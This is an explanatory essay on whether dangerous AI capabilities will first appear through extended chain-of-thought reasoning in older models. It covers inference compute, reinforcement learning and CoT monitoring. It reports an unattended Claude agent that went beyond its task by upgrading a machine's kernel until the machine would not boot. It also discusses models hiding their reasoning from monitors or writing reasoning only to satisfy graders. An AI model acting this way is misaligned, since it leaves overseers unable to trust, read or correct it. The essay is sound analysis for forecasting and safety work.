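# Will new dangerous AI capabilities appear first through extended reasoning in older models?

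## What does the claim say?

A large language model is a program that produces text, and products such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on such models. Developers can solve harder problems by training a stronger model. Anyone using an existing model can also get more out of it, chiefly by letting it write out its reasoning at length before it answers. In October 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued that people will probably see a powerful ability first in a weaker model that reasons at length in text, and only later in a stronger model that needs no written reasoning. If this is right, people would see a dangerous ability early and in a form they can read. This matters to people who forecast AI progress and people who watch AI systems for signs of trouble.

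### Models, tokens and written reasoning

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It is built as a stack of layers that do simple arithmetic. Running the text through all the layers once, which engineers call a forward pass, produces one token. The program adds that token to the text and runs the layers again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The number of layers is fixed, so the model has the same limited number of steps to produce each token, however hard the question is.

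Suppose a user asks a model to multiply 47 by 86. If the model has to answer at once, it must have the start of "4,042" ready at the end of a single pass. If it can first write that 47 times 80 is 3,760 and 47 times 6 is 282, later passes can read those figures from the text and only have to add them. The text a model writes while working towards an answer is its chain of thought, or CoT, which *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer from the Canadian research institute Amii, describes as representing the model's intermediate steps towards a solution. In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, a post that slightly predates the prediction, nostalgebraist calls the written tokens a bottleneck because whatever one step of a long calculation passes on to the next has to go through them. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) cites earlier proofs that a transformer,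 the type of network behind almost all current language models, can in principle compute far more with a CoT than in one pass. It cautions that commercial models differ from the idealized ones in the proofs.

A model's no-CoT capability is what it can do when it must answer at once, without writing any reasoning. This also differs between models. In September 2026, Rohan Subramani compared two OpenAI models without a CoT on multi-hop questions, which require finding one fact in order to look up the next. GPT-5.6 Sol was bad at all the problems he picked out as instructive. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, was good at some, middling at others and bad at the rest.

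At first, users got a CoT by asking for one in their instructions. A reasoning model produces one without being asked, because its developer has trained it to reason at length before answering. Developers do this with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the ones that scored well. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, made the approach famous. Some reasoning models display their CoT. When the programmer Simon Willison ran Qwen3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, its replies started with a visible block containing the CoT.

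Long reasoning costs money, since every token takes another forward pass. Inference compute, also called test-time compute, is the computing used to run a trained model rather than to train it. People can use more of it by having the model produce a longer CoT, or by running the same question many times and keeping the best answer. By the end of 2024, inference compute had become a large part of how the field thought about progress. In a passage that Willison (2024) reposted, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that one now had to account for scaling in both training and use.

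A model can also have a scaffold, which is the program around it that supplies tools, memory, repeated attempts or checks. Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter reprinted an example in *AI #84* (October 2024). The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris had a wrapper around Claude that let it run commands on a computer and see the output. He asked Claude to find a desktop machine on the local network and log in, then walked away and forgot about it. Ten minutes later, Claude had logged in, upgraded the machine's software, including the core of the operating system, and edited the start-up settings. After that, the computer no longer booted. Claude by itself only produces text, and the scaffold turned that text into actions on a real machine.

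Tasks like this one have many steps, so a model's score on short questions is weak evidence of how well it will do on them. Researchers often use a time horizon instead, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human needs for it. A model with a time horizon of two hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

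### Which capabilities count as dangerous

The leading developers publish safety policies that list the capabilities they worry about most and set thresholds at which they must take extra precautions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2026) all list the automation of AI research and help with biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI and Google also list cyberattacks. Google adds harmful manipulation, and Anthropic has a threshold for what *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the governance research centre GovAI, calls high-stakes sabotage.

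OpenAI gives the most concrete definitions. It defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A capability is "High" if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to such harm, and "Critical" if it opens a route with no ready precedent.

In cybersecurity, a model is at the High level if it can, for example, automate a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It is at the Critical level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human involvement, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. In biology and chemistry, a model is at the High level if it can meaningfully help a novice with only basic technical training make a known threat. It is at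 the Critical level if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole laboratory cycle for a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention.

Unlike the other capabilities, AI research is on the list because it could speed up everything else, including the arrival of the other dangers. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold when it helps the company as much as giving each of its researchers a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would. It reaches Critical when it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be gains as large as that from o1 to its successor o3 arriving about every four weeks for several months, five times as fast as in 2024. Anthropic's threshold is AI doubling the overall rate of AI progress, so that two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace would take one year. Anthropic clarified in April 2026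 that doubling its researchers' productivity would not be enough.

OpenAI's Astra has already crossed the Critical threshold for cyber capability, the first of the company's models to do so. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which was then unreleased. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it confirmed that the model met the threshold. The definitions may change, because OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

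### The exchange of October 2024

The newsletter issue with the story of the broken computer also covered the dispute that led to nostalgebraist's prediction. It began when Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI who was pleased about o1, wrote that a model that solves problems through a CoT is easier to keep in line "because we can see its thoughts." The researcher David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, disagreed. Davidad wrote that once a model has more than some 13 to 34 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), greater capability makes its written reasoning a worse guide to the true causes of its answer, unless the answer comes solely from formal methods, such as proofs that a computer can check. In support, davidad posted a chart from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) that seemed to show CoT mattering less in larger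 models.

The chart predated reasoning models, and roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, objected that models that have learned to reason need not behave like models merely prompted to write a CoT. Davidad then argued from first principles that reasoning in text picks up noise, because each written token involves a partly random choice. A network with enough capacity to do the whole search inside its layers will therefore earn more reward in training by doing so. It may then also write a CoT to satisfy whatever process grades the steps. Mowshowitz agreed with davidad.

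nostalgebraist replied in the comments under the newsletter on 3 October. The chart, in nostalgebraist's view, answered the wrong question. It tracked the benefit of CoT on a fixed set of tasks, whereas the tasks that matter for a powerful model are the ones at the very edge of what that model can do, and CoT pushes the edge outwards. The practical consequence was that "our first encounter with any given powerful capability will probably involve CoT" in a weaker model, and not a stronger model that works without it.

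An example followed, using two hypothetical generations of OpenAI's models. Suppose GPT-n can do some task X if it writes out its reasoning, and its successor, GPT-(n+1), can do X without doing so. OpenAI will build GPT-n first, and people will have it reason in text because that is how they use the models they have. So someone will see a model do X before GPT-(n+1) exists.

### Two claims and an assumption

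In this illustration, GPT-n writes out its reasoning and is also the older model. These two features belong to different claims, though they are easy to confuse.

The reasoning-first claim, which nostalgebraist's sentence states, is that people see a capability in a model using CoT before any model has that capability without CoT. The existing-model claim is that people see a capability in an already released model, given more inference compute or a better scaffold, before they see it in a newer model.

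Either claim can hold without the other. Suppose a developer trains a new reasoning model, and on the first day of testing it uses a very long CoT to break into a system that no earlier model could have broken into, however much was spent on running it. If no model can yet do this without CoT, the reasoning-first claim has held, but the existing-model claim has failed because the capability arrived with the new training. Now suppose a security company takes a model that has been on sale for a year and connects it to a program that collects ten thousand short guesses, with no reasoning in any of them, and tries each one against the system until one works. If nobody had seen a model do this before, the existing-model claim has held and the reasoning-first claim has failed.

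Whether CoT comes first matters to people who monitor models, because it determines whether there will be any reasoning to read when a dangerous capability first appears. Whether existing models come first matters to people who test models and forecast their capabilities. A company that tests a model before release wants to know what others will be able to do with it a year later, which depends on elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance out of it. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in use, because scaffolds and techniques keep improving. Google tries to include suitable scaffolds and inference compute in its tests. Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, including prompting the model for a CoT.

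In the reasoning-first claim, "older" means older than the model that can do the task without CoT, not necessarily older than the newest model available. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol could answer, with written reasoning, some of the questions that GPT-6 Astra answers without any. Sol would be the older model even if it had answered them on the day it was released, when OpenAI had nothing newer. A person can therefore accept the claim and still doubt that last year's models have dangerous capabilities nobody has noticed. The claim also doesn't specify the lead time between the first model that does a task with CoT and the first that does it without, which could be several years or a few weeks.

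Neither claim covers whether anyone can read the reasoning, but the hope of an early, legible warning depends on that too. nostalgebraist's earlier post defends reading the CoT as an unusually good way to learn what a model is doing, but concedes that a CoT leaves things out, and expects models to conceal their reasoning if training pushes hard enough in that direction. The computer scientist David Bau told Yascha Mounk in a 2026 interview that most people regard the CoT as "somewhat of a window", to be viewed with some skepticism. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by Korbak, Balesni and other researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, calls CoT monitorability a "fragile opportunity" in its subtitle. It is fragile partly because developers may switch to latent reasoning, in which a model carries its intermediate steps forward as numbers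 instead of words. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) mentions this possibility, along with changes in how developers reward models during training.

Readers can miss the warning even when they have the CoT. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes between a CoT that omits the relevant information, a CoT that contains it in a form that is hard to follow, and a monitor that draws the wrong conclusion from a clear CoT. The monitor is often another AI system. For Astra, OpenAI set up automatic monitors that evaluate the CoT and trigger a security response to interrupt high-risk activity. The monitoring window, the part of the lead time in which someone can read the reasoning and act on it, may therefore be much shorter than the full lead time.

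## How does more computing at answer time raise what a trained model can do?

A model's parameters stay fixed after training, so an older model can show a new capability only if people run it differently. They can have it write a longer chain of thought, let it try many times, search among partial solutions, or connect it to tools and to other copies of itself. These methods all use inference compute, but they stop helping for different reasons.

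### Longer written reasoning

A chain of thought lets a model take more sequential steps than its fixed number of layers allows in one pass. A longer question doesn't add sequential steps, because it only gives each layer more text to process in parallel.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that how much a CoT adds depends on how fast its length grows with the length n of the question. Without a CoT, a transformer can solve only problems that shallow, highly parallel circuits can solve (the class TC⁰). This almost certainly excludes some simple-looking tasks, such as checking whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way streets. A CoT whose length grows with the logarithm of n, about 10 tokens for a 1,000-token question, adds very little. If the CoT grows in proportion to n, the transformer can simulate any machine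 that reads its input once and has a fixed number of states. If the CoT can grow as any fixed power of n, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time (the class P), including the route problem.

The impossibility results depend on conjectures that most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. The positive results show that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. In their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) warn that small choices in how theorists model attention or numerical precision can change what the network can compute.

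He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, asked what a model that has already been through training can do if it loses its CoT. One of their test tasks gives a list of rearrangements of five objects and asks for the combined result. Small transformers that learned to write the running result after each item solved lists of every length tested, up to 128 items. When the researchers erased the CoT, accuracy fell to chance. Transformers that had learned the task without a CoT did well on short lists and failed on longer ones, and the length at which they failed grew with the number of layers. A deeper model can therefore do without a CoT on problems where a shallower one needs it, but a long enough problem of this kind defeats any fixed number of layers. (Some newer designs run the same layers repeatedly, which adds steps without adding text.)

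He and colleagues also erased the CoTs of openly available reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems, which lowered the models' accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. This is weaker evidence, because nobody knows how well a model could do on those problems in a single pass after the right training. But it does show that these particular models rely heavily on what they have written.

More reasoning doesn't always help. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) models a question as a choice among N possible answers and a CoT as a series of smaller choices. In this model, the error of a choice among m options grows as m^(2/d), where d measures how many independent dimensions the input has. If d = 4, the error grows with the square root of m, so choosing directly among 1,024 answers gives an error of √1,024 = 32 in arbitrary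 units. Five successive choices among four options reach the same 1,024 answers with a total error of at most 5 × √4 = 10. With ten yes-or-no choices, the total rises to about 14 because there are more steps that can go wrong. The best number of options per step is e^(d/2), and a CoT that splits the task more finely than that does worse.

A chain of thought could in principle help just by giving the model more forward passes, regardless of what it contains. Researchers test this by replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler, such as a row of dots. In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, nostalgebraist relied on the finding that filler brings no benefit unless a model has had special training. The finding came from *Let's Think Dot by Dot* by Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), who noted that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler on common benchmarks. They then taught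 a small transformer to use dots to find three entries in a list that sum to zero, but this worked only when they trained it on worked solutions whose parts could all be computed in parallel. Training on ordinary step-by-step solutions did not work.

Larger models have since picked up some of this ability without special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found in *Reading Between the Dots* that filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations, but only from 21% to 24% on adding two recalled facts. The gains levelled off and then shrank as the filler got longer. Filler lets a model do more work in parallel, but dots carry no result from one pass to the next, so they don't extend the sequence of steps as real reasoning does. If a dangerous capability first appeared in an old model given filler, that would support the existing-model claim but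 not the reasoning-first claim. There would also be no reasoning to read, although Brauer and colleagues recovered many of the intermediate values from the network's internal numbers.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 2%, ten attempts give an 18% chance of success, 35 give 51%, 100 give 87% and 200 give 98%. With p = 0.02%, 100 attempts give only 2%, and if p is zero, the chance stays at zero however many attempts the model makes.

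The formula applies to one problem at a time, so applying it to an average score can be misleading. A model that scores 2% on a benchmark might have a 2% chance on every problem, in which case 100 attempts at each would solve 87% of them. Or it might solve one problem in fifty every time and never solve the rest, and would still score 2% after 100 attempts.

Someone also has to find the right answer among the wrong ones. At p = 2%, 100 attempts contain on average two correct answers and 98 wrong ones, and picking one at random leaves the success rate at 2%. Taking the most common answer works only if the correct one is more common than any particular mistake. A checker can solve the problem if it is accurate enough, but one that passes every correct answer and 2% of the wrong ones will accept about two of each, so about half of the answers it accepts will be wrong.

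Programmers can often check code by running tests, and an attacker trying to break into a computer learns at once whether an attempt worked. A biologist may need weeks in a laboratory to check one design. Repeated sampling therefore improves an old model's results much more in cyberattacks than in biology, at least until the target's defenders notice the failed attempts.

### Search and self-checking

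Search can keep the correct steps of a solution, whereas repeated sampling discards the whole attempt when one step goes wrong. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each right 60% of the time. A complete attempt succeeds 0.6% of the time, so reaching a 90% chance of success takes about 380 attempts, or 3,800 steps. If a reliable checker inspects each step and allows up to five tries at it, the model reaches the same 90% chance in at most 50 steps.

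A scaffold can run this kind of search from outside the model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews one such method, tree of thoughts, in which a program has the model propose several next steps, rates how promising each looks, and explores the better branches. Reasoning models do something similar inside one CoT when they check a result, find a mistake and go back.

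Search is limited mainly by how well each step can be judged. A proof checker can reject an invalid line of a formal proof, but few tasks come with such a tool, so the model often has to judge its own work. If it makes a mistake because it misunderstands the subject, it is likely to miss that mistake when it checks. More search then spends more compute on branches the model wrongly accepts.

### Tools, memory and several agents

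Tools can give a model abilities it lacks. Davidson and colleagues describe Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other programs. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. A program can also run millions of steps of a calculation for the model and return the result as a line of text. A stored memory lets a model look up earlier work that no longer fits in the text it can read at once.

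In a system of several agents, one copy of the model divides up the work, other copies do the parts, and they exchange results in writing. This suits work with separable parts, such as searching a large body of code for flaws. It helps much less with tasks in which every step needs the result of the one before. The result of He and colleagues applies to a version of this system in which a simple rule, such as a vote, combines a fixed number of passes, because that still counts as a shallow computation.

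The model must also be capable enough to benefit from these techniques. Davidson and colleagues observe that many of them work only in sufficiently large models, so a scaffold written in 2026 may do little for a model from 2022.

### How much training can inference compute replace?

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, gave an early estimate of how much computing at answer time can substitute for training compute. Jones trained about 200 small networks to play Hex, in which two players each try to connect their own two sides of the board. The networks choose moves with the help of a search through possible continuations, so Jones could vary training compute and search separately. With ten times more training compute, a network needed only about one-fifteenth as much search to reach the same playing strength. Each network's strength rose with more search, then levelled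 off.

Davidson and colleagues applied the idea to language models with a measure called the compute-equivalent gain. They take a model trained with compute C and measure its score with some technique added. Then they estimate the training compute C′ that a model would need to reach the same score without the technique. The gain is C′/C, so a gain of 5 means that the technique raises the score on that test as much as using five times the training compute would. They built on earlier work by Villalobos and Atkinson on techniques that improve performance by using more compute at inference.

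| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Inference cost compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step CoT | more than 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times |
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | more than 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 times |
| LATS, a scaffold for agents | more than 10 on a coding benchmark | about 80 times |
| Toolformer | more than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | unchanged |
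| Tree of thoughts | too little data | 100 times |

These figures all come from Davidson and colleagues. Most are lower bounds, and the models they describe are now old. The researchers took the scores from other people's experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. Each gain also applies only to the kind of test it was measured on. For example, training a model to follow instructions produced a gain above 3,900 on instruction-following but none on many other language tasks.

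Still, using ten times as much compute costs far more in training than in answering one question. A developer pays for training once, but Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4, so ten times as much would cost $500 million. If one answer costs a cent, ten times as much inference raises its price to ten cents. Serving millions of users at that price is expensive, but showing a capability once is cheap, and one showing is enough for a "first encounter" in nostalgebraist's sense.

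Giving a reasoning model more attempts at a problem can help far more than training it further, provided that someone can recognize the correct answers. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with reinforcement learning. After five rounds through the training problems, the model solved 37.3% of the problems in two hard test sets at the first attempt, and 75.2% at least once in 256 attempts. Fifteen further rounds raised the first-attempt figure to only 37.7%.

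In other tasks, no realistic amount of inference compute replaces training. A model cannot reason its way to an arbitrary fact that it never learned and cannot look up. Extra attempts help little when checking is slow, when the first failure ends the task, or when the model's chance of success is close to zero. Whether near-zero chances are common depends on what reinforcement learning does to a model.

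### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Reinforcement learning might teach a model to solve problems it could never solve before, or it might only make the model reliably solve problems it already solved occasionally. In the second case, the older model would solve the same problems if given enough attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models, which had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, with versions that had, using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained versions scored higher when k was small, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues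 concluded that training had concentrated the models on solutions they could already produce and had lost some rarer ones. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did extend the range of problems the learning model could solve.

One objection is that base models reach some right answers by luck. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By that standard, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model at every k they tested, up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had also checked for luck, by hand, and found at least one sound CoT for 24 of 25 hard school-level problems that a base model had solved. Wen and colleagues covered more problems, but mostly used another language model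 to judge the reasoning.

Chen and colleagues object to using pass@256 as the measure. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts is almost certain to solve it in 256, so more training on that problem cannot raise pass@256. The training can still make the model's solutions less varied, which lowers its chances on other problems. Average pass@256 may therefore fall even while the model gains new abilities. Chen and colleagues found problems that the trained model could solve and the base model had failed 256 times, though the trained model lost more problems than it gained. Some of the gains may not be new abilities, because a model with a 0.3% chance of solving a problem fails 256 times in a row almost half the time.

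Reinforcement learning struggles with problems beyond a model's reach. A common method scores each attempt by how far it beats the average of its group, so if every attempt fails, they all equal the average and the model learns nothing. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got around this by first showing the model a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems at or just beyond its limit, and repeated the process over three rounds. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by half a point from the base models, whereas this method, which depended on ideas from outside the model, raised it by 9.8 points.

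In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught some copies of a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, some backwards, and some both ways. After reinforcement learning on longer puzzles, the copies with one method levelled off at about 50% or 60%, while those with both passed 95% because they had learned when to use each. None invented a new method. *OMEGA* (2025) similarly found that accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that called for a new strategy.

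Models can learn to combine old skills, though. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of linked problems reached 69% accuracy on chains of three, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Evidence is mixed on how much reinforcement learning changes models internally. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that appear only during reinforcement learning, whereas *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that the training changes a model's outputs but leaves its internal representation of arithmetic errors largely unchanged.

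*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. Training mostly sharpens existing skills where the base model is already strong, as in much of mathematics and coding, and the model forgets some other skills. But long training on hard problems can extend what the model solves in areas where it started out weak. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) also attributes many of the conflicting findings to how well the base model already fits the task.

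This seems the best reading of the evidence, although most of the evidence comes from models of at most 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The evidence also applies only to the existing-model claim, since the models on both sides of these comparisons write out their reasoning. Suppose reinforcement learning gives a new model a 50% chance of carrying out some attack. If the older model had a 0.5% chance per attempt, it could have matched that with 139 attempts and a good checker. If its chance was one in a million, it would have needed about 693,000 attempts, and people testing it would probably have concluded that it couldn't carry out the attack.

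## Does the conclusion follow from the premises?

The story of GPT-n and its successor makes the reasoning-first claim look like simple logic, and it nearly is. Written out in full, nostalgebraist's argument has four premises:

1. Writing a CoT raises the ceiling on what every model can do.
2. Developers build weaker models before stronger ones.
3. People run each model with CoT once it exists.
4. Someone notices what the model can then do.

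Suppose every model has two scores on one scale of difficulty, n for the hardest task it can do without CoT and c for the hardest it can do with CoT. If an older model has n = 40 and c = 60, and its successor has n = 50, the successor is the first model that can do a task of difficulty 45 without CoT. But the older model could already do that task with CoT, so if people ran it that way and someone noticed, they saw the capability with CoT first. The same holds for every task of difficulty between 40 and 50.

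The argument has a small gap, because it works only if CoT raises the ceiling by enough. Suppose the successor has n = 65 instead. Tasks between 60 and 65 were beyond the older model even with CoT, and the successor can do them without it. All four premises are true, yet the reasoning-first claim fails for those tasks. People may still see the successor do them with CoT first, since they usually run new models that way, but the lead time is zero. The claim holds for every task only if each model's c is at least as high as the next model's n. In nostalgebraist's example this is true by assumption, because the example starts from a task that GPT-n can do with CoT.

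In practice the margin looks comfortable. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single index of general capability. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, scores 133.1 on it. DeepSeek-R1, which the company made by training the same base model to reason at length, came out less than a month later and scores 139.7. That 6.6-point gain is about seven times the average step between record-setting models before reasoning models arrived, which was just under 1 point. The comparison is only a rough guide, because V3 can also write a short CoT and the index doesn't measure no-CoT capability. Still, a new model would probably have to be several ordinary steps better than the last one to reverse the order.

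### How each premise can fail

CoT doesn't help a model recall obscure facts that it didn't learn in training. If a dangerous capability consisted mostly of recalling obscure facts, it would appear without CoT as soon as a model had learned them. If models used latent reasoning, extra inference compute would still increase what they could do, but they wouldn't write their reasoning down, so the existing-model claim could hold while the reasoning-first claim failed.

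Developers normally build weaker models first, because stronger ones cost more and draw on what the developer learned from earlier models. But a company can keep a model to itself and release only the next one. People outside the company would then first encounter a capability in the stronger model, even though its staff had already seen it in the weaker one.

People haven't always run models with CoT, either. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano recalled in 2023 that users independently discovered CoT several times within two months of GPT-3's release in 2020. He said it didn't spread because few people had access to GPT-3 and the technique didn't yet work very well. So for a while, most people saw only what GPT-3 could do without CoT. Reasoning models have largely removed this problem, though few users pay for the longest reasoning a model can do.

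The last premise, that someone notices, may be the weakest for dangerous capabilities. Few people ask a model to attack a hardened network, and those who succeed may have reasons to keep quiet. Even evaluators may not publish what they find. In its 2023 report on GPT-4 and Claude, the evaluations team that Christiano had helped start gave the number of agents that completed each task, but no transcripts or details of how it built the agents. Christiano thought the team should eventually publish much more, because developers and governments that underestimate models take too few precautions.

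### What the existing-model claim needs

The existing-model claim requires people to get more out of a model after its release than they did on the first day. A simple formula shows how much more:

ability = b + g × log₁₀(inference budget)

Here the budget is in dollars per task, b is the model's score with a budget of one dollar, and g is the number of points it gains each time the budget grows tenfold. The formula is reasonable only over a limited range of budgets, since gains from inference compute eventually level off.

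Suppose people run a model at budget B₀ when it comes out. By the time its successor arrives, they have raised the budget to B₁ and built a better scaffold that adds s points. The improvement since release is

E = g × log₁₀(B₁/B₀) + s

Before the successor arrives, the older model can newly cross any threshold up to E points above its release-day ability, but none higher. If E is zero, it crosses no new thresholds, so the existing-model claim fails for every capability, however good the model is.

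Let D be the successor's b minus the older model's b. If people give the successor the same budget and scaffold that the older model has by then, the best available ability rises by another D points on release day. The total rise over the generation is E + D, with E from the older model and D from the new one. If capabilities are spread evenly along the scale, a fraction E/(E + D) of them appear first in an existing model. That fraction is above one half only when E is larger than D, so a new capability will probably appear first in an existing model only if people improve that model after release by more than the step to its successor.

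For example, suppose an older model has an ability of 150 at one dollar per task, g is 2, and a dangerous capability requires an ability of 154. All the figures in the table are invented for illustration.

| | Slow release, small step | Quick release, small step | Slow release, large step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until successor | 6 months | 7 weeks | 6 months |
| Older model's budget by then | $100 (+4) | $10 (+2) | $100 (+4) |
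| Gain from a better scaffold | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Older model's best ability | 155 | 152 | 155 |
| Step to successor | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Successor with same budget and scaffold | 158 | 155 | 164 |
| First model to reach 154 | older | successor | older |
| Share of new capabilities seen first in older model | 5/8 = 63% | 2/5 = 40% | 5/14 = 36% |

If the successor arrives after six months and is a small step up, the older model reaches 154 first. If the successor arrives after only seven weeks, it reaches 154 first, because users have raised the older model's budget tenfold instead of a hundredfold and nobody has finished a better scaffold. If the successor arrives after six months and is a large step up, the older model still reaches 154 first, but the successor is the first to reach everything from 155 to 164, which is most of what becomes possible in that generation.

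A short interval between releases doesn't weaken the argument if the capability gain from each release shrinks with it and users improve their methods at a steady rate. If developers released twice as many models with gains half as large, the shares would stay the same. But users' improvements often start slowly, because people need weeks to learn how a model behaves and build tools around it. If a successor arrives during those weeks, the older model can do little more than it could at release.

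Epoch AI's data suggest that this is now the usual situation. From September 2024 to June 2026, thirteen reasoning models set a new record on the index, one every seven and a half weeks on average, and each beat the last by about 2.2 points. With g = 2, users who relied on budget alone would need about twelve times as much per task to match each new record, or more than twenty million times as much after a year. Somebody might manage one or two such increases for an important task, but nobody can keep them up, so over longer periods the existing-model claim depends mostly on better scaffolds.

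Scaffolds, at least, are cheap. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the one-off cost of adapting a model was less than 10% of its original training cost for every technique they reviewed, and often less than 0.1%. They expected released models to keep improving as people discovered more such techniques.

### Large budgets on the first day

The comparison also depends on how people first run the successor. If they start at one dollar per task, the older model at 100 dollars may stay ahead for a while. When someone later spends 100 dollars per task on the successor, it is already an existing model, so any new capability it shows supports the existing-model claim. If the developer offers the larger budget on release day, the same capability arrives with a new model and doesn't support the claim.

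OpenAI does offer extra inference compute on release day. On 5 March 2026 the company released GPT-5.4, which scores 156.5 on Epoch AI's index, together with GPT-5.4 Pro, which spends more compute on each answer and scores 158.6. Seven weeks later it released the ordinary version of GPT-5.5, which scored 158.7. The extra compute had therefore raised the score by about as much as the next model did, and OpenAI's customers had GPT-5.5's level of ability seven weeks before its release. (The uncertainty on each score is larger than the difference between them.) GPT-5.5 Pro, released the same day as GPT-5.5, raised the record by another 3.2 points, to 161.7. The episode fits the idea that more inference compute brings an ability forward, but it gives very little support to the claim that new abilities will appear first in existing models, because OpenAI sold both versions from the start and nobody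 had to discover the stronger performance after release.

The formula also treats g as the same for both models, but a model trained to reason at length can make good use of a much longer CoT than its predecessor, so its lead grows with the budget. Repeated attempts can reverse this effect, because reinforcement learning can make a model lose some of its rarer solutions, as Yue and colleagues found. An attacker who can easily check hundreds of guesses might therefore do better with the older model.

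An older model may have an ability that no one knows how to bring out. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used 120 competition mathematics problems to compare a small base model with a version of it trained by reinforcement learning. The base model got 10.0% right at the first attempt and the trained one 19.3%. The researchers then had the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' preferences differed, which was at about 4% of positions. Accuracy rose to 18.4%. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%.

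The base model was evidently close to much better results. But Zhang and colleagues needed the trained model to identify which tokens to change, and even the opening word was one typical of the trained model. When they used the base model alone, sampling its answers to favour text it already rated as likely, they found no consistent gain on these problems. Even if a scaffold discovered with the successor's help shows that the older model could have done the task all along, it doesn't support the claim that new capabilities will appear first in existing models, because the successor had to exist before the scaffold was found.

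### Christiano's argument about agents

Christiano anticipated much of this in a 2023 post, the source of the remarks about GPT-3. The post defends publishing what evaluators learn about language-model agents, systems that use a model to pursue a goal over many steps. To the objection that such publications would help people build better agents and so speed up AI, Christiano replied in part that better agents might be good for safety.

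Christiano had in mind agents made of parts that each do a task people can understand and pass on results people can read. If such agents work better, developers can reach any given level of ability with "weaker individual models". He thought weaker models were less likely to be deceptive, because he tied that risk to the complexity of each model that developers train as one piece. People can also inspect the steps between the parts. In terms of the formula, he wanted a given ability to come from a low b and a high s.

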